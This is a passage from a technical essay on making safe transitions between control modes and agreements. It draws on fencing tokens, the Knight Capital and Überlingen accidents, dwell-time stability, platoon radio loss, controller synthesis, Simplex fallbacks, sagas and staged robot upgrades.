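2. A's lease expires. Agent B gets permission with token 34, reads "40", subtracts 10 and writes "30". Each of its requests carries the number 34.
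3. A wakes up and tries to write "35" with token 33.
4. The record's server has already seen token 34, so it refuses. A has to get a new token, read "30" and write "25".

Without the tokens, the record would show 35 crates when the warehouse has 25. The refusal doesn't depend on A's or B's clock, and it works even if A hasn't detected that it lost its permission.

Kleppmann recommends sending a token with every access, including reads. If B read the record without sending its token, A's write could arrive between B's read and B's write. The server would accept A's write because it had not yet received token 34, and B would then overwrite what A wrote.

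Google used the same idea in Chubby, a service that grants locks to programs on many machines. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a number that counts how often a lock has passed to a new holder. The holder sends this number with each write, and the file server needs only one extra instruction to reject a lower number. Raft's term numbers serve the same purpose.

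The numbers must never go backwards, even after a crash, so the service that issues them usually needs a voting protocol of its own. Kleppmann criticises Redlock, a lock system that provides no such numbers and requires a client to get the lock from a majority of five servers. One client can hold the lock on servers A, B and C. If C's clock then jumps forward, its grant expires early and a second client can get the lock from C, D and E, so both clients have a majority. Redlock's author published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann still concluded that Redlock was unsuitable where a mistake would corrupt data.

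When agents change an agreement, the operator can give each new version of the terms a higher number, so that a shared resource rejects actions taken under older versions. This works only if the resource can block an action, as a file server does when it rejects a write. An open junction can't stop a robot, so before the change the operator would have to install a barrier that opens only for robots with the current number.

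### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in August 2012 after one server missed an update and a reused flag started the old Power Peg function on that server. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains why the function didn't stop by itself.

Knight's router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent these to the market. Power Peg, a function in the router, originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. When the flag revived the function seven years later, it kept sending orders for as long as it ran. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never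 received that information.

The resulting trades involved 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion worth of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion worth of shares in other stocks.

The firm made matters worse by trying to restore the old version. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, but incoming orders still used the flag in its new sense, so those servers started Power Peg as well. The rollback was itself a transition, and it changed the servers without changing the orders sent to them.

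Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. It had no written rule requiring a second technician to check the installation, and the SEC found that a simple double-check could have averted the event. Staff also overlooked warning emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", which began at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

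Knight could not have used a fencing token at the stock exchanges, because the exchanges had no way of knowing which version of its software had sent an order. But it could have checked orders before they left its own systems. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the router. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have detected the problem without identifying the outdated server, because 212 small customer orders could not account for trades in 397 million shares.

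## Switching control modes in moving systems

Knight Capital could have stopped sending orders at any moment by switching off its servers. A vehicle cannot stop instantly, because it keeps its speed and position when its instructions change. The northbound robot had this problem when it was 1 metre from the junction but needed 2 metres to stop. Control engineers have long studied this problem in machines that switch between control modes.

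### Motion and modes

A *hybrid system* combines continuous motion with a set of discrete modes. A heated room is a simple example: its temperature changes smoothly, while its heater is either on or off. Write x for the continuous state, such as position and speed, and σ for the mode. The state then follows

dx/dt = f_σ(x),

where each mode has its own rule of motion f. The mode can jump but the state cannot, so a machine starts each new mode in whatever state the old one left it. For vehicles that coordinate their movements, an agreement about spacing or priority is a mode, and activation is a switch from one mode to another.

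A mode is *stable* if a machine that stays in it settles at its target, such as the right distance from the vehicle in front. A machine that switches between two stable modes can still fail to settle.

### Two stable modes can be unstable together

Suppose two numbers, x and y, describe how far a machine is from its target, where both are zero. A standard example in control theory uses these two modes:

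- Mode A: dx/dt = −x + 10y and dy/dt = −100x − y
- Mode B: dx/dt = −x + 100y and dy/dt = −10x − y

In matrix form, A is [−1, 10; −100, −1] and B is [−1, 100; −10, −1]. In either mode alone, the state spirals clockwise into the target, turning about five times a second. Mode A's spiral is about 3.2 times as tall as it is wide, and mode B's has the reverse proportions.

Start at x = 1, y = 0, and switch after every quarter turn:

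1. Mode A carries the state from the narrow side of its spiral to the far end, at y ≈ −3.0.
2. The machine switches to mode B, which carries the state from the narrow side of its own spiral to the far end, at x ≈ −9.1.
3. The machine switches back to mode A, and the pattern repeats.

Each quarter turn takes 0.05 seconds and triples the error. After 20 quarter turns, which take just under a second, the error is more than three billion times its starting size. If the machine switched at the opposite points of each turn, the same two modes would cut the error to less than a third each time. An engineer who tested each mode separately would see neither effect.

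### How slowly a machine has to switch

Engineers prove stability with a *Lyapunov function*, a measure V that resembles energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as long as the machine stays in one mode. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) introduced the use of several such functions for machines that switch modes. In the example above, V = 10x² + y² works for mode A and V = x² + 10y² works for mode B. Each shrinks at a rate of 2 per second in its own mode. But when y = 0, mode A's measure is ten times mode B's, so a switch from B to A can multiply the measure by ten without moving the machine.

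To keep the machine stable, each mode has to last long enough to undo the increase from the switch. Suppose every mode shrinks its measure at a rate of at least r, and a switch multiplies the measure by at most m. After t seconds and N switches,

V(t) ≤ mᴺ e^(−rt) V(0).

If the machine switches once every τ seconds on average, each switch and the period after it multiply the measure by at most m·e^(−rτ). This is below 1 when

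**τ > ln(m)/r**.

For m = 4 and r = 0.5 per second, τ must exceed 1.386/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. If the machine switches every 4 seconds, the measure falls by at least 46% per switch. For modes A and B, the limit is ln(10)/2 ≈ 1.15 seconds. That limit is almost exact, because a machine that switches every 1.14 seconds at the worst points still slowly diverges.

Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that the machine may sometimes switch sooner if it switches at most N₀ + t/τ times in any t seconds. Here τ is the *average dwell time*, and the constant N₀ allows for short bursts. They wanted this flexibility because a fixed minimum time between switches can be dangerous. If a supervisor program tries a controller that doesn't suit the machine, a fixed minimum forces it to keep that controller while the error grows, in some nonlinear systems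 without limit.

The supervisor keeps a running error score for every available controller and switches only when another controller's score is lower by a set margin. The margin prevents it from alternating between two controllers that perform almost equally well, but still lets it drop a bad one quickly. Agents that renegotiate their terms could likewise adopt new terms only when the expected improvement exceeds a margin.

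An average dwell time guarantees that errors eventually die away, but they can become large first. Suppose the machine with m = 4 and r = 0.5 averages one switch every 4 seconds but makes three extra switches in quick succession. Its measure can rise 64-fold. If the machine then continues to switch every 4 seconds, the measure may take 27 seconds to return to its starting value.

The bound also depends on which Lyapunov functions the engineer chooses, because a poor choice makes m larger than necessary. Andersen and Hafstein (2025), in *Investigating Average Dwell-Time Constraints on Multiple Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems*, use a computer search to find functions that fit together well, which gives a shorter time that still guarantees stability. A limit that is long enough as a fixed minimum between switches may be too short as an average, as Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025)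 show with a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

A machine can recover from time in an unstable mode, for example while a part is broken, if it then spends long enough in a stable mode. Tripathi and Agarwal (2022), in *Stability of Bimodal Planar Switched Linear Systems*, calculate how long that is. Suppose a fault makes the measure grow at 0.3 per second for 5 seconds, and that m = 4 and r = 0.5 as before. Together with the switches into and out of the faulty mode, this growth can multiply the measure by 72. The machine then needs at least 8.6 seconds in the stable mode to recover.

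### A safe mode entered from an unsafe state

Hespanha and Morse's result requires every mode to have the same target, but new agreements often change the target. If two vehicles keep exactly the distance their old rule requires, their measure under that rule is zero. If the new rule requires a longer distance, their measure under it is positive, even though the distance between them hasn't changed. The bound doesn't apply because multiplying zero by m can't give a positive number.

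Even a single switch can then cause an accident. A state is *safe for a mode* if a machine that starts there and follows the mode correctly never reaches a bad state. Before a machine activates a new mode, its current state must be safe for that mode. A robot's state is safe for the waiting rule only if the robot is at least its stopping distance from the junction. The northbound robot, which needs 2 metres to stop, can activate the rule from 3 metres away, but from 1 metre away it has to finish crossing under the old rule. If it is moving at 2 metres per second and takes 0.5 seconds to respond to the order, it travels another metre before it responds, so it must be at least 3 metres away when the order arrives.

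A dwell time doesn't help here. The longer the robot stays in the old mode, the closer it gets to the junction.

### When a platoon loses radio contact

A platoon is a line of automated vehicles that follow each other closely to save road space and fuel. In *adaptive cruise control*, each vehicle uses radar to measure the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. In *cooperative* adaptive cruise control, it also receives that vehicle's acceleration by radio, so it can start braking sooner and follow more closely. If the vehicles lose the radio link, they must change modes while they are still at the shorter distance.

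Engineers usually state the distance as a *headway*, the gap divided by the speed. Alipour-Fanid, Dabaghchian and Zeng (2017), in *Platoon Stability and Safety Analysis of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, calculated the shortest headways at which a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes along a platoon: 0.284 seconds with a perfect radio link and 2.101 seconds without radio. At 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), these are gaps of 7.1 and 52.5 metres, so when the radio fails, each follower is 45.4 metres closer than its new mode requires.

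Opening that gap takes time. Suppose a follower slows gently, at 1 metre per second squared, until it is 5 metres per second slower than the vehicle ahead, holds that speed, and then speeds up again at the same rate. It reaches the new gap after about 14 seconds. If ten followers lose radio contact together, each needs an extra 45.4 metres, so the last one has to fall 454 metres further behind the leader, which takes 96 seconds with the same limits.

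The danger to the followers changes during that time. If two vehicles travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by the follower's speed multiplied by its reaction delay. With radio and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the follower needs 5 metres, so a gap of 7.1 metres is enough. If relying on radar alone raises the delay to 0.5 seconds, it needs 12.5 metres and will hit the leader if the leader stops hard just after the radio fails. But if both vehicles can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the follower can avoid this collision once it has slowed gently for about a second.

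Designers could close this window by using a headway of 0.5 seconds while the radio works. This would give a gap of 12.5 metres, which is safe for radar-only braking in this example. It would add 5.4 metres of road per vehicle, far less than the 45.4 metres needed to damp disturbances without radio. More generally, the old mode can keep the machine in states that are also safe for the mode that may replace it.

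The 0.5 seconds must include the time the follower takes to notice that messages have stopped. In the design that Alipour-Fanid and colleagues analysed, vehicles send an update every 0.1 seconds, and a follower that misses one keeps using the last value it received. If the leader was speeding up when the radio failed and then brakes, the follower still has an instruction to speed up. Its radar eventually corrects this, but the old message makes the first moments more dangerous.

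### Damping disturbances and avoiding collisions

The headways of 0.284 and 2.101 seconds are limits for *string stability*, which means that a disturbance shrinks as it passes from vehicle to vehicle. If eᵢ is follower i's spacing error, the requirement for n followers is

max|eₙ| < … < max|e₂| < max|e₁|.

Without string stability, light braking at the front can force hard braking at the back. If each follower's error is 10% larger than that of the follower ahead, the tenth follower's error is 2.4 times the first's.

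String stability does not rule out a collision. If the first follower is supposed to keep a 7.1-metre gap and gets 8 metres too close, it hits the leader, even if every vehicle behind it has a smaller error. *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings* (Vegamoor, Yan and colleagues, 2020) also points out that the usual test for string stability measures the total energy of an error over time, but whether vehicles collide depends on the largest error at any moment.

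They proved an upper limit on the largest error for platoons of any length. The limit increases with both the sum of the starting errors and the size of the leader's manoeuvre. The starting errors are small in ordinary driving, but after a radio failure the ten followers' errors under the new mode add up to 454 metres. The theorem still holds, but the limit is then too large to rule out a collision.

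The proof also assumes that no vehicle needs to brake harder than it can. Suppose the leader can brake at 6 metres per second squared and the follower only at 5. From 25 metres per second, the follower needs a gap of 15.4 metres to stop in time, even with a working radio and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. The platoon's 7.1-metre gaps were therefore unsafe for these vehicles before the radio failed.

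The long headway without radio is also specific to one controller. Alipour-Fanid and colleagues assumed that engines and brakes respond with a lag of 0.1 seconds, and they fixed how strongly each vehicle reacts to errors. Vegamoor and colleagues cite an established result that a headway of twice the lag is enough for string stability in radar-only platoons of similar vehicles. With a 0.1-second lag, that headway would be 0.2 seconds, a tenth of the longer one.

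Some controllers offer a stronger guarantee, called *external positivity*, that the gap never becomes negative as long as the vehicle ahead never reverses. Liu, Baldi and Hirche, in *Collision Avoidance in Longitudinal Platooning*, designed a controller that has this property both with and without radio. The two modes use the same headway and react to radar in the same way, so they share one Lyapunov function. A switch therefore doesn't increase the measure, so m = 1 and ln(m)/r = 0, and the vehicles remain stable however often they switch.

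The guarantee against collisions is narrower than the guarantee of stability, because the definition of external positivity assumes that the vehicles start from rest with no spacing error. A vehicle that switches modes in the middle of a manoeuvre doesn't meet that condition. Liu and colleagues simulated radar-only driving that began with spacing errors and included hard braking, and no vehicles collided, but the simulations don't cover every state in which the radio could fail.

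A very short shared headway is also impractical. In their formula, the response to each metre of spacing error is 4τ/h³, where τ is now the vehicle's lag and h the headway. With a lag of 0.1 seconds and a headway of 1 second, a vehicle that is 1 metre too close brakes 0.4 metres per second squared harder. With a headway of 0.284 seconds, it would have to brake 17.5 metres per second squared harder, which an ordinary car cannot do.

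### Losing performance gradually

Ploeg and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a platoon should switch to an intermediate mode when messages stop arriving. The follower replaces the missing radio message with its own sensor-based estimate of the acceleration of the vehicle ahead. This estimate is less accurate than the message and arrives later, but it lets the vehicles stay closer together than they could with ordinary radar-only control. The method aims to preserve string stability, so the designer still has to check separately whether vehicles can collide during the switch.

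The headway can also change in proportion to the quality of the link. Vegamoor and colleagues give the minimum for string stability as

h = 2τ/(1 + γK),

where γ is the fraction of messages that arrive and K is how strongly the follower responds to them. With τ = 0.5 seconds and K = 0.4, the minimum is 0.71 seconds when every message arrives, 0.86 seconds when 40% arrive and 1 second when none do. In a simulation with 40% of messages arriving, they set the headway to 0.75 seconds and had the leader brake hard. The errors grew along the platoon, as the formula predicts. A vehicle can measure γ while driving, so it can start to widen the gap before the link fails completely.

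Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation*, designed a controller that adjusts the headway as messages take longer to arrive. Each car combines information from several cars ahead. When the delay increases, the car proceeds as follows:

1. It checks whether it can keep its headway by giving different weights to the cars ahead.
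2. If it can't, it increases its headway until a solution exists.
3. It notifies every car behind it, because their calculations depend on its headway.

In their test with four one-tenth-scale model cars, the headways of the last car and the car ahead of it had to add up to at least 1.2 seconds plus the message delay. Both cars aimed for 0.8 seconds, so the last car could keep its headway with a delay of up to 0.4 seconds. At a delay of 0.6 seconds, the largest the design allows for, it would have to increase its headway to 1 second. The cars behaved much as the simulation predicted. They handled a first increase in delay by changing the weights, and after a second increase the last car widened its gap.

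Böhm and colleagues proved that each car remains stable however fast the delay varies within its limits. They showed that the cars avoid collisions once the delay is constant and the distances have settled, but they left to future work whether this holds while the headway is changing. They have also not yet developed the rule their method needs to distinguish a lasting deterioration from brief fluctuations. Without such a rule, the cars could keep opening and closing their gaps. The notices to the cars behind travel over the same deteriorating network, so they may arrive late or not at all.

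### Disagreement about which mode is in force

All these designs assume that the controller acts on the vehicle's current mode. In practice, it can act on the old mode for a short time after the vehicle has switched. Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* shows that a linear system can remain stable despite such delays if they are short enough and the average dwell time is long enough. There is no such guarantee if the mismatch can last indefinitely.

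On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after their crews followed instructions from different sources. A Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at about 36,000 feet under air traffic control from Zurich. Both carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision is likely. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, reconstructs the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders.

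| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Pilot starts to descend as TCAS gives the order to climb | TCAS gives the order to descend |
| 21:34:58 | | Pilot starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend and the crew acknowledges it | |
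| 21:35:10 | | TCAS gives the order to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew tells the controller about the TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS gives the order to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They would have moved apart vertically if both crews had followed the same source. Under the controller's instructions, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level, and under TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Likewise, the two robots collide at the junction when each follows a different rule.

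The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict. Three seconds after TCAS issued the command to climb, the copilot pointed it out. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, which stopped the descent from getting steeper, but pushed forward again after the controller repeated the instruction to descend.

The controller's first message took almost eight seconds, and TCAS issued its first climb or descend instructions to both aircraft while he was speaking. He didn't know about either instruction when he repeated the message. The Boeing's crew reported theirs only 13 seconds before the collision, and the Tupolev's crew never reported theirs.

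BFU identified two immediate causes: the controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS order. It also found deeper causes. The rules on TCAS from the international aviation organisation ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. The company that ran the Zurich centre had for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested. *Final Report*, a review of the investigation, also describes major maintenance and upgrade work at the centre at the time.

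All four pilots at the controls of the two aircraft had been trained on TCAS, so more training of the same kind would not have been enough. They needed one rule for which instruction takes priority. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when its instructions conflict with a controller's. *Sky-crashGuide report released* (crashskyguide, 2004), a pilots' forum thread, quotes the BFU's recommendation that ICAO develop a way to send TCAS orders to controllers automatically. A controller who received these orders could stop giving conflicting instructions without waiting for a busy crew to report them.

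## Specifying the transition and its fallback

Agents that are changing an agreement can end up with two sets of instructions and no clear rule about which to follow, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen. The old specification defines correct behaviour before the change and the new one defines it afterwards, but neither covers the change itself. Designers therefore need a third specification, a *transition requirement*, which states what agents must and must not do during the change. They also need a fallback in case the change stalls.

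The rule that keeps both robots out of the junction is a transition requirement simple enough to work out by hand. For larger systems, *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (Leandro Nahabedian and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for computing the steps of a safe change from all three specifications.

### A hospital changes its rules

A *controller* is a program that chooses or permits actions in response to events. *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Business Processes*, by Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues, describes a case study in which the controller decides which activities to offer staff who treat cancer patients. Under the old rules, a doctor prescribes medicine and then signs the prescription. A nurse then either gives the medicine or records that they don't trust the prescription. The new rules add that if test results have arrived, someone must examine them before the doctor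 prescribes. The hospital must make this change while some patients are partway through treatment.

The designers supply the old rules G, the new rules G′, the transition requirement T and a model of what staff can do. Up to four events mark the progress of a change:

- *Begin*: an operator requests the change, which can happen at any time.
- *Stop old*: the controller stops guaranteeing the old rules.
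- *Start new*: the controller starts guaranteeing the new rules.
- *Reconfigure*: the controller brings in any new equipment or software. The hospital example has no such step.

Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, give the conditions that a solution has to meet:

1. G holds until *stop old*.
2. T holds throughout.
3. G′ holds from *start new* onwards.
4. After *begin*, the controller eventually carries out the other events.

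For rules like the hospital's, conditions 1 to 3 are safety properties and condition 4 is a liveness property.

A program then searches for a controller that meets all four conditions, a process called *controller synthesis*. The search resembles solving a game, because the controller decides which activities to offer but the staff decide which to carry out. The program first marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state from which an event the controller can't prevent could lead to a marked state, and every state in which all the controller's own moves lead to one. It repeats this second step until it finds nothing more to mark. If the change might begin in a marked state, no controller can guarantee safety from there. The program also has to find the unmarked states from which the controller can bring the change to an end.

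The old controller keeps running during the search, so the controller that the search produces has to work from any state the system may have reached when the search ends. Zudaire and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone that is carrying two packages to a location when its mission changes. The same computed controller handles two cases. If the search finishes before the drone arrives, the drone keeps both packages, because the new mission sends them elsewhere. If the search finishes later, the drone has already dropped them and is carrying a third.

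### Comparing transition requirements

Nahabedian and colleagues first ran the hospital example with no transition requirement. The program found a solution, but the solution allowed the sequence *begin*, *stop old*, give medicine, *start new*, in which the patient receives medicine without a signed prescription. Both the old and the new rules forbid this, but the sequence meets every condition because no rule applies between *stop old* and *start new*.

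They then forbade all activity in that gap:

T∅ = □((old stopped ∧ ¬new started) → no activity)

Here □ means "at every moment". The controller now has to drop the old rules and adopt the new ones between two activities, so every activity falls under one set of rules or the other, and nobody can give unsigned medicine.

The patient can also be at risk even when staff obey the rules in force at every moment. The old rules don't record the arrival of test results, so results may already be waiting when the new rules start. The controller has no record of them, so it lets the doctor prescribe without looking at them.

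A third requirement deals with this. After *stop old*, the controller lets staff do only one thing, examine the tests, and the new rules start once someone has done so. This step complies with neither set of rules, because the old rules don't include it and the new ones allow it only after staff have recorded that results arrived. The safest of these transitions therefore needs a period when neither set applies and a separate rule governs what staff can do.

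| What staff may do in the gap | Remaining danger | States in the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | A nurse gives medicine without a signed prescription | 18,667 |
| Nothing | A doctor overlooks results that arrived before the change | 9,817 |
| Examine tests only | Treatment waits until somebody examines them | 11,155 |

The method guarantees that the transition meets the requirement, but a designer still has to think of the right requirement. Here, T∅ would have let a doctor miss a test result, even though it looks like a sensible default for any system.

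### When no safe transition exists

Some requirements are impossible to meet. Nahabedian and colleagues tried one that let the new hospital rules start only if nobody had yet prescribed medicine. Once a patient has a prescription, the requirement can never be met, so before the hospital begins the change, the program reports that no solution exists.

The old and new rules can also conflict so directly that there must be a gap when neither set applies. In an example by Zudaire and colleagues, a drone patrols the left side of an area and must not enter the right side, where people or other vehicles may be working. The new mission reverses the two sides. Wherever the drone is, it would break one mission's rules, so it can't adopt the new mission before dropping the old one. The designers allow a gap but restrict the drone to two cells at the bottom of the area until the new mission starts.

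A small real drone flew a similar mission. During the gap, it obeyed neither the old no-fly zone nor the new one and avoided only fixed obstacles. That is safe for the drone, but the zones exist to protect others. If people move into the new zone when the operator announces the change, the drone may still be there. The operator would have to keep both zones clear until the drone reports *start new*, which a requirement for the drone alone doesn't cover.

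Sometimes a safe transition exists but the system isn't yet in a state where it can switch. Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues note in *Assured and Correct Dynamic Update of Controllers* that earlier automatic methods assumed the system would eventually reach such a state by itself. Their own method steers the system there. Suppose the delivery drone's new mission forbids carrying three packages at once, and the change arrives while the drone is carrying two packages to where it must collect a third. The controller follows the old mission until the drone has dropped off the two and collected the third, then switches to the new one.

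### What the computation costs

The hospital's old and new controllers had 188 and 2,291 states, so each transition controller in the table is several times larger than either. Nahabedian and colleagues also computed changes to a review process for doctors, an insurance process and a computer repair service. The repair service has 18 activities, compared with the hospital's six, and needed 43,307 states under T∅, about 4.4 times as many as the hospital. The researchers give no running times.

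For rules of this kind, search time grows polynomially with the number of states, but that number grows exponentially as activities or drones are added. If each activity can be on or off, six activities have 64 combinations and 18 have 262,144. Two drones that can each be in 1,000 states have a million joint states. Zudaire and colleagues computed changes for one drone at a time and left fleets for later work.

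On a laptop, their searches took between 1.8 and 36.8 seconds, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for the original missions. Map size is a poor predictor of search time. A mission with 1,251 locations took 1.8 seconds because a separate routine supplied the locations one by one, while a mission that modelled each of its 48 locations took 15 seconds. Half a minute is acceptable for a drone that can continue its old mission during the search, but too long for a platoon that has just lost its radio link.

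One way to avoid the wait is to do most of the computation beforehand. Twenty safety rules that an operator can switch on or off give more than a million combinations, too many to prepare one by one. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) computes one controller for each rule, then at run time combines the controllers for the rules that are switched on. The combined controller permits an action only if every active controller does. It then removes actions that lead to dead ends, which can occur when two rules each allow a robot some action but no action is allowed by both.

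*Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) handles a wider class of rules but needs more computation. Its worst-case time is doubly exponential in the length n of the specifications (it can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ). It also treats unfinished work differently. In the drone method, the new controller drops every open obligation of the old mission, such as a pending delivery, unless the transition requirement preserves it. In *Live Synthesis*, the new system inherits every open obligation. In the paper's example, a satellite has to replace its software because one of the ground stations it serves has failed. If another station is still waiting for an instruction, the new software has to send it. Forgetting to write a requirement therefore loses a promise under the drone method but not under *Live Synthesis*, which makes inheriting the safer default for agents that make promises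 to outsiders.

### Handing over before it is too late

A transition is guaranteed to finish only under certain assumptions about its surroundings. In the hospital model, staff and software take turns, so somebody eventually examines the tests. If nobody does, the transition stalls. Zudaire and colleagues give their drone a preset fallback controller, which takes over if the current plan doesn't allow for an event that occurs. Such a fallback can still come too late, for example when a robot is already too close to the junction to stop.

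The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in 2001, addresses when to switch to the fallback. It gives a machine two controllers. One is complex and performs well but may contain faults, and the other performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A small decision program lets the complex controller run the machine only while the simple one could still take over and keep it safe. The states from which the simple controller can do this form the *recoverable region*. The Boeing 777, one of Sha's examples, has a backup flight controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

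Suppose a robot that has to wait at the junction is running new, untested software, and its simple controller does nothing except brake. At speed v and with braking b, it can stop in time if its distance d from the junction is at least v²/2b. But the decision program checks only once every Δ seconds, and in the worst case the new software accelerates at the robot's maximum rate a until the next check. The new software may therefore stay in control only if

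**d ≥ vΔ + aΔ²/2 + (v + aΔ)²/2b**.

The terms with Δ and Δ² give the distance the robot covers before the next check, and the last term is its stopping distance after that. At 2 metres per second, with a and b both 1 metre per second squared, the simple controller has to take over at 2.41 metres with ten checks a second and at 7 metres with one check a second.

The decision program doesn't have to detect or diagnose faults in the new software, so Simplex is well suited to an agent whose faults nobody can list in advance. Simplex's guarantee does depend on the simple controller, the decision program and the physical model being correct. For example, worn brakes that deliver half the assumed force would invalidate the calculation.

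Simplex was also designed for one machine. With two robots, one could switch to its fallback while the other stays on the new agreement, which would put them on different terms again. Like the interim rule at the junction, the fallback therefore has to be safe whether the other robot is following the old terms, the new terms or the fallback too.

### Rollback and compensating actions

Another response to a stalled or faulty change is *rollback*, or returning to the old agreement. Rollback is also a transition, as it was at Knight Capital, so it needs its own requirement. It is possible only if the old version still exists and can read whatever the new one has written, and if the agents have done nothing irreversible.

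If agents have done something irreversible, they can only make up for it. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long database job, which they called a *saga*, into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each with a *compensating action* C₁ to Cₙ. If the job fails after step j, the system runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

If T₁ charges a customer, C₁ is a refund. Compensation doesn't erase the step, because others may have acted on it in the meantime. The customer might have missed a rent payment before the refund arrived.

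Compensation can be part of a transition requirement too. In the repair service that Nahabedian and colleagues studied, a new rule requires a supervisor to approve each price estimate before the customer sees it, but some customers already have unreviewed estimates. Under T∅, the service delays the change for those jobs. Under the alternative requirement, the service sends those estimates to the supervisor at once, and if the supervisor rejects one, staff contact the customer and apologise. The new rule then applies sooner, but the service breaks some promises to customers.

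As a transition proceeds, rollback becomes more expensive and finishing becomes cheaper. Let uᵢ be the cost of undoing step i, including compensation, and wᵢ the cost of carrying it out. After k of n steps, finishing is cheaper when

u₁ + … + uₖ > wₖ₊₁ + … + wₙ.

Suppose a supplier is moving ten customers to a new order form. Moving a customer takes one hour, and moving one back takes three, because staff have to correct the orders the customer has already placed. After k customers have moved, rollback takes 3k hours and finishing takes 10 − k, so finishing is quicker once at least three have moved. This comparison only applies if the new form works and the change has stalled for some other reason, such as a staff shortage. If the form loses orders, moving more customers adds to the damage, and rollback can be right even after nine have moved.

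Physics limits when a moving machine can safely abandon a transition. Before each take-off, pilots work out a speed called V₁. Up to V₁, they can still stop on the runway. Beyond it, they continue even if an engine fails, because the aircraft can fly on the remaining engines but can no longer stop in time. They may not attempt the take-off if there would be a stretch in which they could neither stop nor continue safely. In any transition, agents likewise need to be able to finish or go back safely at every point. They also need to know in advance which to do, because if half finish and half go back, the group enters a new mixed interval.

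### Testing whether an upgrade can be undone

*Governed Capability Evolution* makes the ability to recover a condition for installing an upgrade at all. It sorts failed upgrades of a robot's skills into four classes:

- *Interface breakage*: the rest of the system calls the new version in a way that no longer works.
- *Policy breakage*: the new version does things that the existing safety rules don't cover.
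- *Behavioural regression*: the new version may succeed more often but also acts less safely, for example by retrying too many times.
- *Recovery degradation*: if the new version fails, the system can no longer interrupt it or return to the old one.

Recovery degradation is easy to miss. In one example, a new version of a grasping skill succeeds more often, but it grips 40% harder and skips a check of the object's alignment that the rollback procedure relied on. Each grasp stays within the force limit, so a monitor that examines one action at a time detects no problem.

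The researchers tested their staged procedure, which runs from static checks to monitoring after activation, on a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. In *shadow* mode, a candidate ran alongside the old version and received the same live inputs but didn't control the arm. Of all the regressions detected in the isolated sandbox tests and shadow mode, shadow mode found 40%, including every case of unstable retrying.

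Over 15 runs of six upgrade rounds each, the researchers compared this procedure with installing every candidate immediately and with never upgrading.

| Final round | Never upgrade | Install immediately | Staged procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The safety gain is large and statistically significant. The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that the procedure also keeps most of the benefit of upgrading. Immediate installation raised task completion by 7.4 percentage points over never upgrading, and the staged procedure raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. The results varied so much between runs that this comparison is uncertain.

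In a further test at three levels of strictness, the procedure stopped every faulty candidate. The paper also reports "false accept" rates of 54% to 64%, which can't be literally true if no faulty version got through. It explains that stricter settings reject more candidates, which suggests that these rates are the share of harmless upgrades the procedure rejected.

Rollback was the weakest part, restoring a safe, working state in about 80% of attempts when the researchers disturbed an upgraded skill with sensor noise, delays or unfamiliar objects. Using recorded runs rather than a repeat of the experiment, they estimate that this rate would fall to 58% without the check on recovery before installation. Rollback failed about one time in five in a simulation with one robot, which is a strong reason not to make it the only fallback.

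### When stopping is unsafe

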